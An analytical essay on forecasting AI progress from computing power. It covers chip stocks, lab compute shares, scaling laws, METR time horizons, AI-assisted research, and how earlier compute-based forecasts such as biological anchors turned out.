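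Large sites also come online in stages. Construction of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024. According to Epoch AI's data, the campus had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 that December and 510,000 in May 2026, with a million expected in November. A forecast that gives the whole site a single opening date will misstate its capacity for more than a year.

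### Old chips

Retiring old chips barely affects the total stock while it grows this fast. If the stock triples each year, chips more than four years old make up about 1% of it, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its count. But that share would be 6% if the stock doubled each year and 20% if it grew by half, so any forecast of a slump has to include retirements.

Depreciation in company accounts is a poor guide to how many chips will stop working. Around 2023, Microsoft and Alphabet both raised the assumed life of their servers from four years to six. The change cut Alphabet's depreciation expense that year by $3.9 billion. Meta went from four years to five and a half in stages. Amazon also reached six years, then went back to five for some equipment in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. It also took a $920 million charge for equipment it was retiring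 early. Wachter and Wachter, who collected these changes, assume that AI capital depreciates by 25% a year.

That is a sensible rate for the equipment's loss of value, but it shouldn't go into the retirement term. A chip that has lost a quarter of its value still does as many operations per second as before. Taking 25% off the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would remove 4 million, probably far more than owners have switched off. Companies short of power might scrap working chips sooner, since newer chips do more with the same electricity.

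### Did building slow down in 2026?

Edelman and Ho used their rule to predict that growth in compute would slow. They argue that investors will fund a thousandfold increase in smaller steps, waiting to see what each one earns before deciding on the next. As projects take longer, that evidence arrives later, which delays the next round of funding. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay it to about 2035.

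In 2026, OpenAI's spending was tripling and Anthropic's quadrupling, both faster than the 2.2-fold trend that was expected to weaken. The record for a single data centre rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI later projected that it would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

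Planned growth looks slower after mid-2026. In the same projections, Colossus 2 reaches 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site exceeds it until October 2027. From there to Hyperion, the record doubles about every ten months instead of every seven. This could be the start of what Edelman and Ho predicted, or some sites that will open in 2027 may not yet have been in the data. Even in September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

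Worldwide growth in new capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This drop does not support Edelman and Ho's prediction, because it came before they wrote and followed a one-off surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Further slowing since 2024 would support it, but the signs of that in Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis are not statistically significant.

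Growth in the total stock has slowed more visibly. Epoch AI earlier put it at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It was about threefold in 2025, and Epoch AI puts it at 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. This is mostly a delayed effect of the same drop, because the stock keeps growing quickly for a while after growth in additions slows. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too, and about 53 million H100-equivalents will have been sold by the end of 2026, with perhaps 33–42 million of them running.

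2026 is an early test. Under Edelman and Ho's rule, doubling a project's scale adds less than four months to its lead time, which is hard to see in a year or two of data. Labs can also avoid most of the lead time by renting chips that somebody else has already installed, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

Investor caution, the other half of the argument, is harder to judge. The Information describes capital as the main emerging bottleneck, but an August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. By then, however, the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

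### Who gets the compute

Forecasting the most capable models requires knowing how much compute each lab can use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI estimated this for December 2025. The last two columns compare its central estimates with the higher and lower figures for the world's working compute.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
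| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five probably had less than half of the total. That conclusion holds comfortably with the shorter installation lag, but it has only about a 50% chance of being right with the longer one.

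Total capex is a weak signal of frontier training because much of the compute goes to other uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest Meta used about half of its own for recommender systems. If the five labs have 38% of working compute, use half of that for research and development, and put 10–23% of the research budget into final training runs, those runs take about 2–4% of the world's AI compute. This is only a rough estimate because the inputs come from different labs and years. Still, the labs could double their final training runs and add only a few percent to total demand for chips. A large order for Meta's advertising systems, meanwhile, would raise capex without helping to train the next frontier model.

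The dilution can also hide a slowdown. A lab's compute grows by the growth factor of the world total times the growth factor of the lab's share. Suppose the world total used to triple each year but now only doubles, while a lab's share rises from 10% to 20%. The lab's compute still quadruples, and nobody looking at its models would notice the slowdown. Something milder happened in 2025, when OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's.

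Labs' share of the world's compute can't keep rising forever. In an example from Epoch AI, two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. They reach about 80% within five years. Additions to the world's compute are now growing only 2.5-fold a year, and if the total grew at that rate, the two labs would reach 80% in about three years. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, also expects two labs to control most of the world's compute soon.

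After that the labs can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the whole economy.

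## Predicting capability from computing power

Once forecasters know roughly how much compute a lab will have, they need to estimate how much better its models will be. Researchers have measured this relationship fairly well for single training runs. It is much less certain for a whole lab over several years, because a lab also uses compute to look for better methods.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

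A language model learns by predicting text one fragment, or token, at a time. Training it takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. They are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the error that more training could still remove.

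Test scores rise less evenly with compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. On that curve, ten times the compute raises a score of 30% to about 49%, but a score of 90% only to about 95%. Forecasters who look several years ahead therefore prefer measures with no maximum score.

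Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. If new methods reach last year's results with a third of the compute, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year's methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to measure the gain directly by finding the first model to reach a given level of capability and checking how much less compute later models needed to match it.

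Estimates of the yearly gain in computing efficiency vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer figure of about sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold.

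### From compute to longer tasks

The time horizon, a measure with no maximum score, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR measures it on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do most of the tasks to show how long each one takes a human. METR then fits a curve for each AI model that relates its chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

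Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a link between the growth of this horizon and the growth of compute. They start with

*Y = F(A × C)*

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. Algorithms improve through experiments:

*yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

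E is experimental compute. A higher λ means extra experiments speed up progress more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster.

Dividing the improvement by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. When experiments increase quickly, A grows faster, and that makes the next improvements harder until the two effects balance. At that point A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so

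*growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E*

Now suppose that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then

*growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)*

If training compute and experimental compute both grow as fast as the lab's total research and development (R&D) compute, the two results combine into

*growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute*

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this formula, both rates could be steady only if γ stayed constant, which makes F a power law. As long as γ stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

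Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so something that quadruples each year would double each year if its growth rate halved. Suppose a lab's compute has been quadrupling yearly while the time horizon has doubled every 7 months. If compute slows to doubling yearly, the horizon will double every 14 months. After two years it will be 3.3 times as long, instead of 11 times.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, increasing training compute tenfold without changing methods makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Increasing compute tenfold for both training and experiments makes it nearly 8 times as long, once the experiments have produced better methods. So a lab that cuts experiments to fund a larger final run may gain little after the next release.

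Whitfill and colleagues tested only the link from effective compute to time horizon, using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so compute varies while algorithms barely change. If F is a power law, the points should lie on parallel straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. With a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation across the 30 points (R² = 0.906).

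The lines flattened somewhat at the top. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the largest model probably had too little for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same prediction error, and R² rose to 0.949. This is decent evidence for a power law within two model families. But Qwen's horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the test didn't measure whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms at the assumed rate.

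### The projection for 2033

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. It would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

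The same formula gives an estimate of the effect of flat budgets. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, estimates that the compute of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because of rising budgets. If budgets stayed constant, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as computation got cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly a quarter of the old growth rate, so a 7-month doubling time would lengthen to about 26 months.

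Both calculations assume that compute affects capability without delay. But a lab needs time to build larger training runs, and it can keep finding improvements with the chips it already has. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress won't look much slower until 2031 or 2032. With a delay that long, a milestone expected in 2029 would still arrive on time.

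The formula also excludes progress from AI doing the research, because it assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version that added human researchers, assuming their numbers at OpenAI would keep growing. In that version, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This still doesn't account for AI researchers, which, unlike human staff, get much more capable with each new model.

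When Whitfill and colleagues gave F a different shape, with γ declining as scale increases, the one-week milestone was delayed by seven years instead of two. The flattening in the Llama data weakly suggests such a decline.

### What METR has measured since

The time horizon METR measures has grown faster than the trend the projection started from. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more long tasks. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the full period, but every 131 days among models from 2023 onward, which is about sevenfold growth a year. Up to 2025, the time horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's R&D compute had grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship still held, sevenfold growth in the horizon would require roughly sevenfold growth in compute. OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold in 2025, so something besides compute was probably adding to the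 pace.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. If time horizons had doubled every 7 months after GPT-5, it would have been about 4 hours. These estimates are getting less reliable, because METR has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Since May it has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

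In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results looked consistent with roughly on-trend progress. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

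Time horizons need fewer than four more doublings to grow from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours. That would take until mid-2027 at the recent pace, or early 2028 at the slower long-run pace. Both dates fall before a slowdown starting in 2028 would have much effect, so the projected four-year delay for one-month tasks now looks unlikely. Horizon growth could still be proportional to compute growth. If it is, a slowdown in compute growth would delay the tasks that models still can't do by then, but this can't be tested until the slowdown happens.

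### How much of the gain comes from compute

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, compute accounts for about 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve sixtyfold, its share is only 25%. The formula in Whitfill and colleagues implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

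Mertens and colleagues found a much larger role for compute at the frontier. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, before most reasoning models came out, and excluded any reasoning models. They used a regression to attribute differences in MMLU-Pro scores to training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's efficiency, and factors specific to each model. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in their last.

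That result depends heavily on the two endpoint models, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. In their data, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. At the usual growth rate of fourfold a year, compute would have grown only about ninefold in the 19 months between the two releases. Llama 2 was a low starting point, since GPT-4 was already out and had taken roughly 25 times as much compute. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is also an estimate from outside OpenAI, and is about 13 times the one in *Slowdown After 2028*.

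Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same period. Compute itself grew ninefold, so the two contributions would be nearly equal. When they repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, compute remained the largest factor. Still, a forecaster should probably treat 80–90% as the high end and expect compute to supply closer to half of a typical year's progress.

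Compute predicts capability less well for models below the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. Even within one developer, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as compute-efficient as models near the bottom. So total spending can help predict when a new capability first appears, but it is much less useful for predicting when a small, cheap model will have it.

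Dividing progress between compute and algorithms assumes that the two can be separated, but experiments suggest that they often can't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small language model to measure how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed about 8-fold, even including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer used in today's language models. An earlier study had estimated the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

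Much of the gap seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as performance improved. Extending the curves to the compute used in 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage for the Transformer and a total gain of about 3,360-fold from all improvements. Two changes that help more at larger scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, account for 88% of that total gain when measured logarithmically.

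The figure of 352 could easily be wrong, because it extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters to Llama 2, which had about 2,400 times as many. But the advantage was already growing within the range tested. If this holds more generally, some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress takes effect only as compute grows, so a slowdown in spending would reduce both compute growth and the gains from that progress.

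*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If their supply were fixed, they would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do. If so, past data would exaggerate how much a shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress.

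### Reasoning training

Reasoning training gave labs large gains for little extra training compute. In this later stage, a model practises on problems and learns to work through them at length before it answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. The reasoning stage likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's original training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on additional ordinary training would have made almost no difference.

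R1-Zero, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, improved even more. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition went from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as its original training.

A forecast based on training compute would have missed both jumps. Some of the compute moved to inference, since a model that thinks for longer uses more compute on every question. Counting only training compute therefore understates how much compute the gain required, at least for people who use the model heavily.

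Labs could also increase the compute used for reasoning training quickly only while the amount was small. Epoch AI found that this compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for ordinary training. At those rates, reasoning training that starts with 10% as much compute as ordinary training catches up in four to seven months. After that, it can't keep growing faster than the lab's total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, therefore predicted that growth in the time horizon would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

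Published training totals leave out other compute too. Some models learn by imitating a larger "teacher" model, whose training isn't counted in the smaller model's total. Others train on text that another model wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such text took about a quarter as much compute as the main training. A lab's total R&D compute includes most of this work, so it should predict capability better than the FLOP count of one finished model.

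### Do the labs with the most compute have the best models?

Compute and capability both rise over time, and comparing labs at about the same time removes this shared trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, allows such a comparison. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. The table applies this estimate to each lab's total compute at the end of 2025, assuming every lab put the same share into training.

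| Lab | Compute relative to OpenAI | Predicted ECI gap from OpenAI | Best ECI score later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.00 | 0 | 166 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.91 | −0.6 | below Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 0.68 | −2.5 | 164 |
| Meta | 0.57 | −3.6 | below Anthropic |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.36 | −6.7 | below Anthropic |
| Leading Chinese labs | probably under 0.36 each | more than −6.7 | below Anthropic |

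The two scores, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The same two labs still held the top two places in November with newer models, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The entry for Chinese labs follows from Epoch AI's judgement that the five American labs had more compute than any other developer.

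The ranking by compute mostly matches the ranking by capability. OpenAI had the most compute and the highest score, and its lead over Anthropic was close to what the compute gap predicts. Google DeepMind is the exception, with about a third more compute than Anthropic but a lower score. However, Epoch AI's ranges for these two labs' compute overlap a lot, so it is uncertain which had more.

This is a weak test of whether compute matters, because the predicted gaps are small. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, so releasing a model a few months later could change a lab's rank. The ranking also depends on the subject. On software engineering, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164.

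Compute also moved between labs during the year. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 added about a quarter to its December total and removed about half of SpaceXAI's. Differences in efficiency might explain some of what remains, but Mertens and colleagues couldn't estimate the efficiency of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI precisely enough to rank them.

### When AI does the research

AI models now do some of the work of improving AI. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, capability could accelerate without any increase in spending. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this feedback would sustain itself. It depends on the product of three quantities:

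*return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1*

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has grown at about the same rate. For the effect of algorithms on capability, they use the 6.5 ECI points above. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

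Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per ECI point. In a survey, Anthropic's researchers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in early 2025, and the company's models had gained 16 ECI points since then, which works out to a compound gain of about 9% per point. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, so the true average was probably lower. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing, which an average over the whole period doesn't show.

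METR studied research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

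METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested only one task, and its results are easy to measure, unlike those of much research.

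Choosing which experiments to run is harder to automate, and it directly affects how much compute research needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark of Anthropic between the AI research decisions of Claude and those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Better decisions could let a lab learn as much from fewer experiments, and progress would then depend less on buying extra chips.

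The usual reply is that AI research still requires experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and check new methods, and that the benefits of some methods appear only in large training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

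They also describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors were still finding improvements, for about $2,500 per 1% increase in speed. Spending more on AI research therefore doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress, at least once the easy improvements are gone.

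Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the reply, because extra AI labour sped up progress without running into a shortage of compute. He still finds it plausible that compute will limit progress later, especially if many of the best algorithms work only at larger scale.

If AI systems do more of the research, capability might depend less on spending, and the formula in Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose a lab's compute quadruples each year, and better AI researchers also make each unit of experimental compute four times as useful each year. If the lab's compute growth then halves, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about a third instead of a half. This assumes the AI researchers keep improving at the same rate after the slowdown, which they probably wouldn't, because their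 improvement depends partly on compute.

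## How earlier forecasts based on computing power turned out

Forecasters have used computing power to predict AI progress since at least 2018, so their early forecasts can now be checked. Such forecasts can be wrong about how much developers will spend, how much compute the money will buy, or what the compute will achieve. The best-known ones were accurate about compute per dollar, mixed on spending, and weakest on what the compute would achieve.

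### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for "several more years", partly because the largest runs still used hardware costing only a few million dollars. Greg Brockman told a congressional committee that the company expected the growth to continue for five more years.

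Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could sustain the growth in computing power used for the largest AI experiments. That computing power was growing tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold every 4–12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1–1.4 years. Carey started with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, at a cost of about $10 million. At that pace, the cost would reach $20 billion in 3.5–4.5 years, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development. A government willing to spend $200 billion could sustain the trend for five or six years, and much cheaper chips might extend it to ten.

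The trend ended long before it reached either limit. In *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser calculated that a model on the trend line would have taken about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days to train when GPT-3 came out in 2020, but GPT-3 took about 3,600. (A petaFLOPS-day is about 10²⁰ operations.) Five more years at the 2018 pace would have multiplied compute by about 200,000, but GPT-4, released in 2023, took only about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

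Affordability doesn't explain the shortfall. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost about $3 million, and Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. If the trend had held, the cost would have risen roughly a hundredfold between the two. Carey's limits were correct as upper bounds, which is how Carey had described them, but they gave little help in predicting when growth would slow.

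Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise with later data. If the price of compute stayed constant, training a model on the trend line would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, so they concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They were right, and their conclusion didn't depend on accurate prices, because even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

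They also concluded that progress would have to rely more on algorithms and applications than on scaling up compute. But compute kept growing quickly after the old trend ended. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Knowing that the steeper trend had to end was therefore little help in predicting how fast compute would grow afterward.

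### A trillion dollars and a programming test

A second CSET report, *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), made a more specific forecast about capability. OpenAI had tested models of different sizes on short programming problems and fitted a power law relating the results to compute. *Scaling AI* converted the compute into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and extended the curve.

| Training budget | Share of attempts that succeed |
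|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | about 91% |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in budget removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures. Raising the budget from $1 billion to $1 trillion adds about 11 percentage points to the success rate.

Lohn pointed out that the record on the test was already 94.4%. The record holder had adapted GPT-4 for programming instead of training a larger model. Lohn estimated that reaching the same score through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

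The comparison is loose, because the curve covers 23 fairly easy problems and the record covers the whole test. But GPT-4 scored only 67% on the whole test without the adaptation, which cut failures from 33% to under 6%. If ten times as much computing power removes a quarter of failures, matching that improvement would take more than a million times as much computing power.

This doesn't mean that clever adaptation is worth a million times more compute in general. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures adaptation techniques by how much extra training compute would produce the same gain on a given benchmark. Many of these techniques, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, help in only one domain, while extra training compute tends to help with many kinds of task.

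Lohn's curve was a poor guide to future capability because developers changed their training methods. It was fitted to older models, so it couldn't have included the later gains from reasoning training. The curve may well have been accurate for a single training method at increasing scale.

The pass rate may also understate the benefits of scale. Suppose a job needs ten programs and fails if any one fails. A model that succeeds 74% of the time on each program completes the job only 5% of the time, but one that succeeds 91% of the time completes it 39% of the time. Lohn also noted that small improvements might suddenly "unlock" complex tasks.

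The larger mistake in *Scaling AI* was to infer that diminishing returns were making companies reluctant to spend more. Lohn based this on good statistical evidence that growth in training compute had slowed. The gaps between OpenAI's main models had also been doubling, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. If that had continued, GPT-5 would have arrived in late 2028, but it came out in August 2025. Hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 is on course to be more than five times its 2023 level.

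### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" tried to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute, allowing for cheaper chips and better algorithms. Her median date was 2053, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

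Her forecast of compute prices was very accurate. She assumed they would halve every 2.5 years, which means about 32% more compute per dollar each year. AI chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year.

She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $480 million in total in 2024. If they took the same share of its research compute budget in 2025, they cost nearly $900 million in total that year. Her $1 billion for a single run was therefore probably slightly too high. The growth she assumed after 2025 already looks too slow, since OpenAI's total compute spending was on course to triple in 2026.

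Superforecasters, who had performed unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, did worse. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared their answers with Cotra's assumptions. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 had already cost around $100 million by early 2023.

Cotra's big error was to expect algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated that their efficiency triples each year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more directly than general ability, and her 30% a year is equivalent to a halving every 2.6 years. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu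 and colleagues, later estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, although she had become slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. So higher expected spending can't explain why her date moved by more than a decade.

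### Davidson's version

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, kept Cotra's basic approach and added a feedback loop in which AI helps with research. The model's median date for AGI was 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. Like Cotra, Davidson was close on spending and prices but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms.

Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, according to figures John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's research. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth, though the original settings of Davidson's model imply about 2.5-fold. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for 57–77% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, depending on which forecast figure is right. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither forecast included.

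Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives 2030 for full automation with Crox's numbers, but that result depends on more than one changed input. Faster growth alone moves the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. Getting to 2030 also requires a guess about how much AI research the models of 2024 could already automate. That guess cuts the effective compute needed for full automation several thousandfold.

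Correcting one input with hindsight may also be too generous to the forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed other assumptions to keep a date that sounded reasonable. So far, only the forecast's inputs can be judged right or wrong, because AGI could still arrive in 2043 or 2053.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that, if existing trends continued to the end of the decade, the largest models would take 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI also expected the world's installed AI compute to grow 2.3-fold a year. The actual growth was about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

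Growth in the largest single training run is harder to confirm. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, as of early 2026, no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. On Epoch AI's trend, the computing power used in the largest run should have grown four- or fivefold in that year. But developers disclose so little that AI Futures Project's estimate could easily be wrong.

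Epoch AI's capability forecast extrapolated only benchmarks on which scores were already rising with scale. Epoch AI said models had not yet improved much at some other tasks, such as proving a substantive new theorem without human help. Little more than a year later, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's predictions, which it had called a minimum, but it shows how much a forecast of this kind can leave out.

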